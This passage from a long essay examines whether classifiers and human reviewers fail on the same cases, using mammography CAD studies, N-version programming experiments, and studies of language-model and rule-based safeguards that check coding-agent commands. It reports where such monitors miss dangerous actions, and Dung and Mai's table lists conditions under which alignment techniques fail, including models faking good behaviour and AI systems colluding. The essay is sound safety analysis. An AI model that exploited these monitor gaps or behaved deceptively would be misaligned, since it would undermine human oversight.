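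The second shortcut comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst estimates the probability *n* that a person fails a task, then raises it if the task follows a related failure. The handbook defines five levels of dependence between tasks. In the table, both tasks have a basic error rate of 1%.

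| Dependence | Formula for failing the second task after failing the first | Result for *n* = 1% | Both tasks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *n* | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19*n*)/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*n*)/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + *n*)/2 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Under these formulas, there is a limit to how much a more careful checker can help. Even if *n* were zero, the chance of failing the second task after failing the first would be 5% at low dependence, 14% at moderate and 50% at high. So at high dependence, even a checker who makes no independent mistakes can at most halve the number of failures.

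The analyst chooses the level by judgement, based on factors such as whether the same person does both tasks and how close together the tasks are in time and place. Two analysts can choose different levels, and moving from low to high dependence multiplies the joint failure rate by more than eight in this example. The handbook covers tasks done by people, so applying its levels to a classifier and a reviewer is only an analogy.

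### Five routes to a joint failure

**Shared difficulty** causes joint failures in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A faint tumour in dense tissue looks much like its surroundings, so both software and a radiologist may miss it, even if neither has access to the other's result.

**Shared information** can make the classifier and the reviewer both fail on an otherwise easy case, as when glare spoils one of Queensland's traffic photographs. A more skilled reviewer would not help, but a second camera at another angle might. When both fail because the case itself is hard (shared difficulty), a reviewer with different training may see what the first one missed.

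**Shared latent conditions** affect both layers for a period, as in the earlier example of the short-staffed team. Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies here too, with weeks in place of cases. The variance between weeks explains the entire gap between the 0.9% joint miss rate expected under independence and the actual rate of 2.7%.

Unlike the other causes, **influence of the output** also breaks conditional independence. A reviewer who sees that the classifier has not flagged a scan may become more likely to miss a tumour on it. Hiding the output would prevent this, but not failures caused by a faint tumour, a spoiled photograph or a shortage of staff.

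**Reliance** on a classifier grows as it builds up a good record. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of dangerous cases and the reviewer misses 20% of those, for a joint miss rate of 6%. A new version misses only 10%, but the reviewer comes to trust it and now misses 60% of the dangerous cases it lets through. The joint rate is still 6%, so the better classifier has made the pair no safer. An investigator could not be sure from these figures that reliance was to blame, because the cases the new version still misses are probably harder than the ones it has learned to catch.

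*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) works out how a safety calculation changes when a machine influences the person using it. The paper studies computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the breast X-rays used to look for cancer. The software's designers meant doctors to examine the images first and then look at any marked areas they had overlooked. Under that procedure, a cancer goes unnoticed only if both the software and the doctor overlook it. Once the area is noticed, the doctor must still judge correctly that it looks like cancer, and that step has no backup.

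Suppose the software overlooks 25% of cancers, the reader overlooks 15%, and the reader wrongly dismisses 10% of the cancers that either one notices. If these failures are independent, the reader and software together would miss about 13% of cancers, while the reader alone would miss 23.5%. Even if the software overlooked nothing, they would still miss 10%, because the reader would dismiss that share.

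Strigini and colleagues doubted that this calculation could be trusted. The same cancers may be easy for both to overlook. A reader may also judge an area differently depending on whether the software marked it, and may not notice and judge areas in two separate steps at all. They therefore proposed a simpler formula with fewer assumptions:

miss rate = (share of cancers the software marks × reader's miss rate on those) + (share it fails to mark × reader's miss rate on those).

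Both of the reader's miss rates have to be measured while people are using the software. Combining the software's performance with that of readers working without it would leave out the software's influence on readers.

### Cancers the software failed to mark

The same research group at City University in London then measured those miss rates. In an earlier British trial, 50 mammogram readers had examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with a CAD tool and once without. The trial found no significant difference in how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests. But the software missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show reliably what readers do when it fails.

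For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only harmless areas on 11 and nothing on the other 9. Twenty readers from the original trial examined the set with the software's marks. They recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers ran a second study, in which 19 other readers examined the same cases without the marks.

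| What the software did | Cancers | Share recalled by readers with the software | Share recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The last column isolates the effect of shared difficulty, because its readers never saw the software's output. They still recalled 90% of the cancers it had marked and only 46% of those where it had marked nothing. Comparing the last two columns gives an idea of the software's influence. When it marked nothing, the share of cancers recalled was 25 percentage points lower among readers who used it than among readers who didn't.

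Six experienced readers looked at the images again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When those six were excluded, readers still recalled fewer of the completely unmarked cancers with the software (33%) than without it (54%).

The two groups of readers may also have differed in skill. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers at random. The group with the software included more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), which does not suggest it was less qualified. But it did 9 points worse on the cancers the software had marked correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. If those 9 points reflect a general difference between the groups, that leaves about 16 of the 25 points that could be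 due to the software not marking a cancer.

The test also overstated how often the software fails. The software missed two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about 30% in the original trial, and nobody had told the readers that the miss rate was higher. The figures are good evidence that a missing mark can mislead a reader, but they don't show how many cancers a real screening programme would miss as a result.

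### Hard cancers in the original trial

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), a later analysis of the original trial, supports the finding that the same cancers tend to be difficult for the readers and the software. It defines a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the software. It also divides the readers into the 6 who were best at telling cancers from healthy cases and the other 44.

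| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| The 44 other readers, without the software | 90% | 29% |
| The 6 best readers, without the software | 92% | 40% |
| The software alone | 82% | 27% |

The readers' scores had to differ between the columns because the researchers used those scores to sort the cancers. The software's scores are more informative because the researchers didn't use them for sorting, and the software still did far worse on the difficult cancers. The software's percentages are approximate. They imply that it marked 41 cancers correctly, but another table in the paper gives 45.

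Across the 44 readers, a typical reader missed about 25% of the cancers, and the software missed about 32%. If their misses were independent, 8% of the cancers would get past both. If their misses were independent only within each column, the covariance formula puts that figure at about 14%. This estimate includes no influence of the software on the readers, because they worked without it.

Povyakalo and colleagues also found that the software helped some readers and hindered others. The 44 readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers when they used it, while the 6 best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. These effects partly cancelled out in the trial's average. The finding about the best readers is less secure, because it rests on six people and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. Those readers might also have done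 worse the second time because luck had helped put them in the top group. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this unlikely, since readers' ranking was only weakly related to how many cancers they caught.

A reader can correctly recall a patient without having noticed the cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined 2,889 of the trial's written reports to see which areas readers had marked as suspicious. In about 13.5% of the correct decisions to recall a patient with a less obvious cancer, the reader had marked a harmless area and missed the cancer. Counting recalled patients therefore understates how often readers miss cancers. Readers were also less likely to detect a cancer if the software had not marked it, which fits the results of the 2004 study.

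### Why complacency is not the only explanation

Some readers may have stopped looking carefully when they saw no marks. This is the simplest explanation, but others also fit the results.

A missing mark is evidence that a case is healthy. In each set of 60 cases in the original trial, only one or two unmarked cases were cancers, while 6 to 11 were healthy. Readers who took a missing mark as a good sign had learned something true about the software. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, so the same habit misled them.

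The readers had little chance to notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. This is the growing reliance described earlier, and it shows that a reader can keep relying on the software's good record after its performance has changed.

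The 2004 study suggests that some readers also noticed a cancer as an ambiguous area but decided it was probably harmless because the software had not marked it. These readers were looking carefully, but they mistakenly used the software as a second opinion on what an area meant, when its designers intended it only to point out areas to examine.

*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes another possibility, that readers change their threshold for recalling a woman. A screening clinic can recall only so many women. If the software's marks lead to extra recalls, readers may compensate by requiring stronger signs of cancer in unmarked areas. They might then find more cancers overall but miss some they would have caught without the software.

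False marks can cause misses as well. An earlier evaluation of the software found about two marks per case. Most of these must be false, because few women in a screening population have cancer. Checking them takes time and attention that the reader could have spent searching the rest of the image. A correct mark among several obviously false ones may also look false. Readers can even rely on software they don't trust if a case is very uncertain and they have no better evidence.

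Some of these explanations apply even to readers who search every image with full care, so careful reading alone would not make their misses independent of the software's.

### Are people and models different enough?

One argument for human review is that people and AI models are so different that they should make different mistakes. Ghanem argues more cautiously that a human reviewer and a model learn in different ways, from different data and for different purposes, so their failures should be less closely linked than those of two similar models. Ghanem cites research on adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool a classifier. The same alterations often fool other models, but they affect people much less, and only when people have very little time to look.

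This is good evidence that people can protect against that kind of attack, but weaker evidence about ordinary cases. Attackers choose alterations that fool the software without looking strange to a person, whereas faint tumours are not selected to fool only the software. Using two different layers helps only to the extent that they do badly on different cases. The mammogram readers and the CAD software worked very differently, but both did badly on the same cancers.

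Ghanem accepts that people and models can share failures, and argues that whether they fail independently depends on the particular pair and the mix of cases they handle. A reviewer's errors may be nearly independent of one classifier's errors but closely correlated with another's, and a software update or a change in the cases can alter that relationship. In the example with easy and hard cases, if the hard share rises from 10% to 20%, the joint miss rate doubles to 5%, even though neither layer has become worse at either kind of case.

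Ghanem hypothesises that reviewers are more likely to miss the same cases as the classifier if they see its verdict before forming a view, but says this still needs a direct test. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, asking people to judge first made little difference, so an organisation can't assume that changing the order will be enough.

The difference between people and models is therefore a reason to expect a reviewer to catch some of a classifier's misses, but it doesn't let us predict how many. Of the 20 cancers that the software missed in the 2004 study, readers without the software recalled an average of 57%, and readers with it recalled 39%. Until someone tests a classifier and reviewer together on the cases they will face, the only safe assumption is that their joint miss rate could be as high as the lower of their separate miss rates, which would mean that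 the weaker layer adds nothing.

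## Testing whether layers fail independently

Engineers tested whether separately written computer programs fail independently long before anyone ran such tests on a classifier and a person together. Eckhardt and Lee modelled such programs, which come from N-version programming, an idea from the late 1970s. Writing N versions used to cost about N times as much as writing one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are now experimenting with many versions again, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

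### Twenty-seven programs, one million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large experiment that tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment, and each got a different set so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

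Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, or just under 1%.

To see how many joint failures independence would allow, let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the programs' failure rates. If they fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

If the programs fail independently, the probability that exactly one fails, *P*₁, is the sum of *P*₀*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all the programs, where *P*₀ is the probability that none fails and *p*ᵢ is the probability that program *i* fails. The probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. With the failure rates in the experiment, two or more programs should fail together on about 127 inputs in a million, but they did so on 1,255. The standard deviation of the expected count is about 11, so the excess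 was about 100 standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared failures came from understandable mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. All the shared faults in the first analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. In a questionnaire, the programmers named largely the same parts of the problem as hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty.

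The experiment drew years of criticism from supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes and answers their objections. The critics called the programming casual because, they said, the students followed no common standard and 200 test cases were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments, and that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 cases were run. The critics also thought that a six-page specification left little room for the programs to differ. Knight and Leveson replied that it was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmer, whereas the 64-page specification in the critics' latest experiment prescribed algorithms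 in detail.

Another dispute was over whether to count identical faults or failures on the same input. The critics had found few identical faults in their own programs. But a majority vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined how different faults lead to such failures.

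The reply is convincing on independence itself. The critics had not tested it, and a NASA-led project that did, using 20 programs from four universities, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. John Kelly, one of the critics, co-wrote the project's published report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Stricter development might still make failures less dependent; nobody had compared two ways of developing programs for the same problem. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their own programs.

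Combining programs can still help when they don't fail independently. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average failure rate fell from 700 in a million to about 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

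### Measuring the overlap

Testing two layers together starts with a table of which cases each one misses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) did this for safeguards on software agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. The safeguards check each command before it runs. Two of them, both language models, judged the same 560 dangerous actions.

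| | Second model misses | Second model catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model misses | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| First model catches | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

Each model misses 10.5% of the actions. Independence would predict 59 × 59 / 560, or about 6 joint misses, but there were 29. The correlation φ (phi) expresses this excess as a single number. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of dangerous cases and both miss a share *J*, then

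φ = (*J* − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

It is zero under independence and negative if the layers tend to miss different cases. For the two models it is 0.43.

Only layers with equal miss rates can reach a φ of 1. If *p*₁ is the smaller rate, the upper limit is

φ_max = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))).

Two of Knight and Leveson's programs show how φ can understate overlap. A program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on 936, including all of those 323. The overlap was as large as it could be, so the California program was useless as a backup for the Virginia one. Yet φ is only 0.59, which a reader might take as a moderate correlation.

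Yang also converts the joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers, the number of independent layers that would produce the same result. If *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product), then

equivalent layers = ln *J* / ln *g*.

The two layers in the earlier example, which each miss 10% of dangerous cases, are equivalent to 2 independent layers if their joint miss rate is 1%, about 1.4 if it is 4%, and 1 if it is 10%. The two language models in the table are equivalent to 1.32 independent layers.

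This measure also needs a reference point, because its lowest possible value exceeds 1 when the layers' miss rates differ. Suppose one layer misses 1% of cases, and another misses 50%, including all of that 1%. The second layer catches nothing that the first misses, but the formula gives 1.74. Yang therefore reports each result beside its floor, the value for complete overlap. Layers can also score high and still miss many cases. Two independent layers that each miss half of all dangerous cases score a perfect 2 but let a quarter of those cases through.

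### Rules and language models as layers

Yang's full study used 1,119 actions with known labels: 560 dangerous, 379 harmless and 180 in between. One layer was a set of 174 rules that matched patterns in a command's text. The other four were language models, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, that judged each action. The results below count an action as caught only if the layer stopped it.

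| Layers | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Any two language models | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| All four language models | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| The rules and one language model | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

The median correlation (φ) was 0.43 between pairs of models and 0.01 between the rules and a model. The rules combined with any one model were equivalent to more independent layers than all four models together.

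Using models from different companies barely helped. Yang also tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and pairing it with each of the others was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two models from one company. Earlier research on language models that Yang cites agrees with this. Kim et al. (2025) found that when two models from different companies both answer wrongly, they give the same wrong answer more often than not. Goel et al. (2025) found that models are worse at overseeing other models whose errors resemble their own. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, adds that language models used as judges tend to prefer their own answers and that elaborately written wrong answers can mislead them. In one setting, such answers raised the share of confident mistakes from 1.5% to 7.9%. A second model that is also misled by elaborate writing would offer little protection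 against these answers.

Yang's results also show that a layer's own accuracy can be a poor guide to what it adds. For each possible set of three models, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but a further layer caught. Across the four sets, the rules added 86 catches and the fourth model added 22. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but added nothing to the 86, because they caught no action that all three models in any set had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions, still added nine catches.

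None of this establishes that the rules and the models fail independently. Yang's standard, set in advance, was that the odds of one layer missing should change by less than a factor of two depending on whether the other missed. No pair met this standard, and three of the four pairs had too few cases for any result to meet it. Failing to detect dependence in a small sample is weak evidence of independence.

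The rules also had an advantage in most of the test because they came from Yang's own project, which had tuned them on one collection of 300 actions and patched them after failures on another of 630. On the remaining 189 actions, which covered unfamiliar subjects, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous ones. Yang then tried a set of risky commands from another team, and every layer missed most of them. When the rules were paired with a model on this set, the two layers' failures were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

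Yang also could not determine why the models failed together. Shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and how misses were counted.

### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

The layers in Yang's study could also refer an action to a person for review. Of the 560 dangerous actions, the OpenAI model referred 47 and the other layers referred between 2 and 17 each. The OpenAI model missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if referrals count as catches, which makes it the most accurate layer by far. Counting referrals as misses raises that figure to 9.8%, similar to the other layers' rates.

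Counting referrals as catches instead of misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in the OpenAI model's favor. The model went from an ordinary layer to the most accurate one, and from being as closely correlated with the other models as they were with each other to being the least correlated. The apparent benefit of using another company's model about doubled. As a fourth model, the OpenAI model seemed to add 21 catches instead of 13. On one collection, pairs of the rules and a model beat pairs of models in only 6 of 12 tests, down from all 12.

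The model's 47 referrals block nothing unless a reviewer acts on them. Counting them as catches assumes the reviewer would block all of them, and counting them as misses assumes the reviewer would block none. Yang's study included no reviewers, so it can't show how many would have been blocked.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 people

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's coding agent stopped asking users to approve each action by default and left most of those decisions to a classifier. Before the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At some point in each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. The vendor running the study recorded whether the tester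 approved it, and no dangerous command ran.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). The testers approved 800 of the commands that the classifier blocked, and blocked only 6 that it allowed. Anthropic doesn't report how many commands got past both, but that number can be calculated from its counts. Anthropic also didn't publish the table or the figures derived from it, which are calculated from the same counts.

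| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the testers both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 (910 × 116 / 1,053) expected if they failed independently. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. The correlation φ is small, at about 0.09, but such unequal miss rates cap it at 0.14. Together, the classifier and testers count as 1.92 layers, where complete overlap would give 1.88 and independence would give 2, so they are only about a third of the way to independence. Requiring both to approve a command would have reduced misses from the classifier's 116 to 110.

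If the 1,053 results were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If it used nine, each would have gone to about 117 testers, and a single command that the classifier always misjudged could account for all 116 of its misses. The 5% would then measure how people respond to that one command and would be weak evidence about the classifier's misses in general.

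The testers never saw the classifier's verdict, so the experiment can reveal cases that are hard for both the testers and the classifier, but not whether seeing a verdict would have influenced the testers. It also leaves out false alarms, because the comparison covers only dangerous commands.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed level. This fits alarm fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the position of the dangerous command was random, and testers who reached the fiftieth request may have differed from the rest. The decline doesn't explain why the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, because only the testers got worse. In the earlier example of the short-staffed team, the extra joint misses arose because both layers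 got worse in the same week.

How well each layer performs depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure that the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in real use, compared with 11% in the experiment. People can also do far better than Anthropic's testers, who missed 86% of threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a web game, played 40,000 times, in which players approved or rejected an agent's commands and missed about a third of the threats. The two groups saw different commands, and the players only had to spot threats, while the testers were trying to finish some coding.

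These two figures show roughly how much the reviewer matters to Yang's counting problem. If people blocked 13.6% of the OpenAI model's 47 referrals, the model and reviewer together would miss about 49 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 8.7%. If people blocked two thirds of the referrals, the combined misses would fall to about 24, or 4.2%. The two-thirds rate may be closer to the truth, because a person who receives a referral already knows that something looked suspicious, but nobody has measured the actual rate.

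### Testing a system at work

An organisation can't learn its joint miss rate from ordinary records, because nobody notices a dangerous case that every layer has missed. The classifier's known misses are misleading too. The organisation usually knows about them only because a person caught them, so in those cases alone the person would seem to catch everything.

A seeded test avoids this by slipping cases with known answers into normal work. Airport X-ray machines, for example, occasionally insert an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. The machine records whether the screener reports it, then reveals that the threat was not real. Anthropic's dangerous commands were also seeded cases.

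To measure joint misses, the organisation has to run each seeded case through both layers and record both results. The cases must include some that the classifier misses. If a hospital seeds only obvious tumours that its software always marks, it will learn how readers respond to correct marks but not what they do when the software misses a tumour. Zhang recommends a similar test for systems that use software agents, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults to see whether each safeguard catches the kind it is meant to catch. Zhang would also include harmless cases, since a layer that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

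Seeding artificial dangerous cases can make people look better than they are, because people who see danger more often have reason to lower their threshold for acting. The artificial cases may also be recognisable, such as a gun whose outline is too sharp. Adding fewer of them shifts the threshold less but makes the test take longer.

Seeding alone doesn't show whether the classifier's output influences the reviewer, so the organisation can also withhold the output in a random selection of cases. Suppose a hospital seeds 200 scans showing cancers that its software failed to mark and, for a random half of them, tells readers that the software's result is unavailable. If readers recall 46 of the 100 patients without the result and 21 of the 100 with it, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Those percentages come from the 2004 mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, who could not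 rule out that their two groups of readers differed in skill, a doubt that random withholding would remove. Withholding could harm real patients whose scans the software marked correctly, so the hospital could show the result after the reader records a first decision.

A third method is to give a random sample of finished cases, including unflagged ones, to a second reviewer who sees neither the classifier's output nor the first decision. This can reveal real misses that no seeded case resembles. But the second reviewer will also miss some, and the usual way of estimating how many depends on the assumption under test. If the classifier catches *A* dangerous cases, the reviewer catches *B* and both catch *C*, then under independence the total number of dangerous cases is about

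*A* × *B* / *C*.

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught 937 dangerous commands and people caught 143, including 137 that both caught. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 978 dangerous commands. The two layers caught 943 between them, which leaves an estimated 35 that both missed. There were actually 1,053 dangerous commands, and both layers missed 110 of them. Even the modest dependence between the layers made the estimate of commands missed by both less than a third of the true number.

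The results of these tests apply only to the layers as they were when tested. In Yang's study, an older version of one Anthropic model missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions, while a newer version missed 95. Differences in how Yang ran the two tests may explain part of the gap. For another model, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version from the one Yang had requested, and in 36 of those only a field in the call records showed the change. An organisation that doesn't log the version may not know which classifier it has tested.

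### Why rare joint misses need large samples

The better the layers are, the harder they are to test together. If a test of *n* dangerous cases finds no joint misses, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Yang's smallest collection of familiar actions contained 129 dangerous ones, and no model missed an action that the rules also missed. This shows only that the joint miss rate there for the rules and any one model is probably below 2.3%. The rules missed about 6% of those actions, so with a model that missed 10%, independence would predict less than one joint miss among the 129. Finding none therefore can't distinguish the rate independence predicts from one three times as high.

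The number of cases needed grows quickly as the miss rates fall. Suppose an organisation wants to know whether its layers fail together at the rate expected if they were independent, or at twice that rate. It would need roughly the following numbers of cases to have an 80% chance of telling the difference.

| Each layer misses | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if twice as high | Dangerous cases needed |
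|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 4,600 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 114,000 |

In both rows, the organisation would compare an expected 11 joint misses with 23. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the running example of 10,000 cases, it would have to handle 114 million cases to see 114,000 dangerous ones. Knight and Leveson could reach a clear answer because a computer ran their million inputs, but a radiologist can't read a million scans for an experiment.

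Testing takes less work if the organisation collects cases that the classifier is known to miss and gives only those to people. With 100 such cases, it can estimate the people's miss rate on them to within about 10 percentage points. Multiplying that rate by the classifier's miss rate gives the rate at which both miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 commands. If those commands were all different, the testers' estimated catch rate on such commands is between about 2% and 11%. It is hard to find cases that represent the classifier's misses in real work, including those that nobody has noticed.

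No feasible test is large enough to verify the most demanding safety targets. American regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that directly would take about three billion failure-free hours of operation, or more than 340,000 years for a single system. Engineers could instead test two versions separately and multiply their failure rates, but this works only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption at such low failure rates either, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify accepting it without proof.

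### Comparing failure modes on paper

Where researchers can't collect enough data, they can at least ask which conditions would make each safeguard fail. Dung and Mai (2025) did this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for seven techniques meant to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

Three of the techniques train a model on ratings from people (human feedback), from another model that follows written principles (AI feedback), or from a supervisor less capable than the model (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering looks for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and adjusts those patterns. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models and uses the combined results to train a stronger model. Scientist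 AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai judged which techniques each of seven conditions could defeat.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, perhaps debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
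| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, perhaps iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps iterated amplification and Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
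| Models draw dangerous lessons from their training | All except Scientist AI |

The three rating techniques share five of the seven conditions, so using them together may add much less safety than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only the last one. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining those two, although it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

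The table records judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some of the judgements are hard to reconcile. Dung and Mai count iterated amplification as one of the two techniques with the fewest weaknesses, yet their discussion allows that models trained with it might deceive or collude, which would give it more weaknesses than representation engineering. Their list of conditions is also incomplete, so two techniques that share no weakness in the table may still share one it omits. The table covers only ways of building and training a model, not monitoring by classifiers or people.

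The larger limitation is that a list of shared conditions doesn't include probabilities. If a condition defeats two techniques whenever it occurs, their joint failure rate is at least as high as the chance of that condition, but the table doesn't show whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in three. For a classifier and a reviewer, such a list is more useful as a plan for testing. Queensland's camera operators could list glare, darkness and obstructed windscreens, insert test photographs of each kind, and count how often the software and the reviewers both fail.

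## Designing and regulating the human layer

An organisation whose layers fail together can change what the classifier flags, what the reviewer sees or what happens after the reviewer decides. Each change can affect how many dangerous cases get through, how many harmless cases lead to action, and how strongly the two layers' failures depend on each other. Improving one of these often makes another worse.

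### Fewer alerts, sorted by severity

Hospitals can reduce alarm fatigue by removing alerts that are usually false. At the Alabama hospital that Masud and colleagues studied, 70% of drug-allergy alerts were for patients who had already received the drug. Suppressing those alerts would cut the yearly total from about 101,000 to 30,000.

Some of the suppressed alerts would have been correct, so the classifier would miss more cases. Patients benefit only if staff act on enough of the remaining alerts. In the Seoul emergency department described earlier, doctors accepted 13 of 28 relevant alerts. If a redesign removed four relevant alerts along with most of the irrelevant ones, doctors would have to accept more than 13 of the other 24 to make patients any safer, raising their acceptance rate from 46% to more than 54%.

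A hospital can also keep its alerts but interrupt doctors only for the serious ones. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two medical centres that used the same database of drug interactions. One tiered its alerts by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Prescribers accepted 29% of interrupting alerts at the first centre and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the software at the first centre did not let prescribers override those. The 100% is therefore not evidence of better judgement, and blocking overrides leaves no remedy if a severe alert is wrong. The two centres may also have differed in other ways.

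Neither measure helps with dangers the classifier never flags. Tiers also add a risk, because a deadly interaction placed in the lowest tier may get no more attention than one the software missed.

### Showing people when to doubt the output

The EDPS recommends that systems give operators a confidence score with each output. The score can help operators accept fewer wrong outputs if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong, but it can do harm when the system is confident and mistaken, as when the postal machine reads a 7 as a 1. Explanations carry a similar risk. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from a machine-learning system. Their accuracy fell when wrong advice came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

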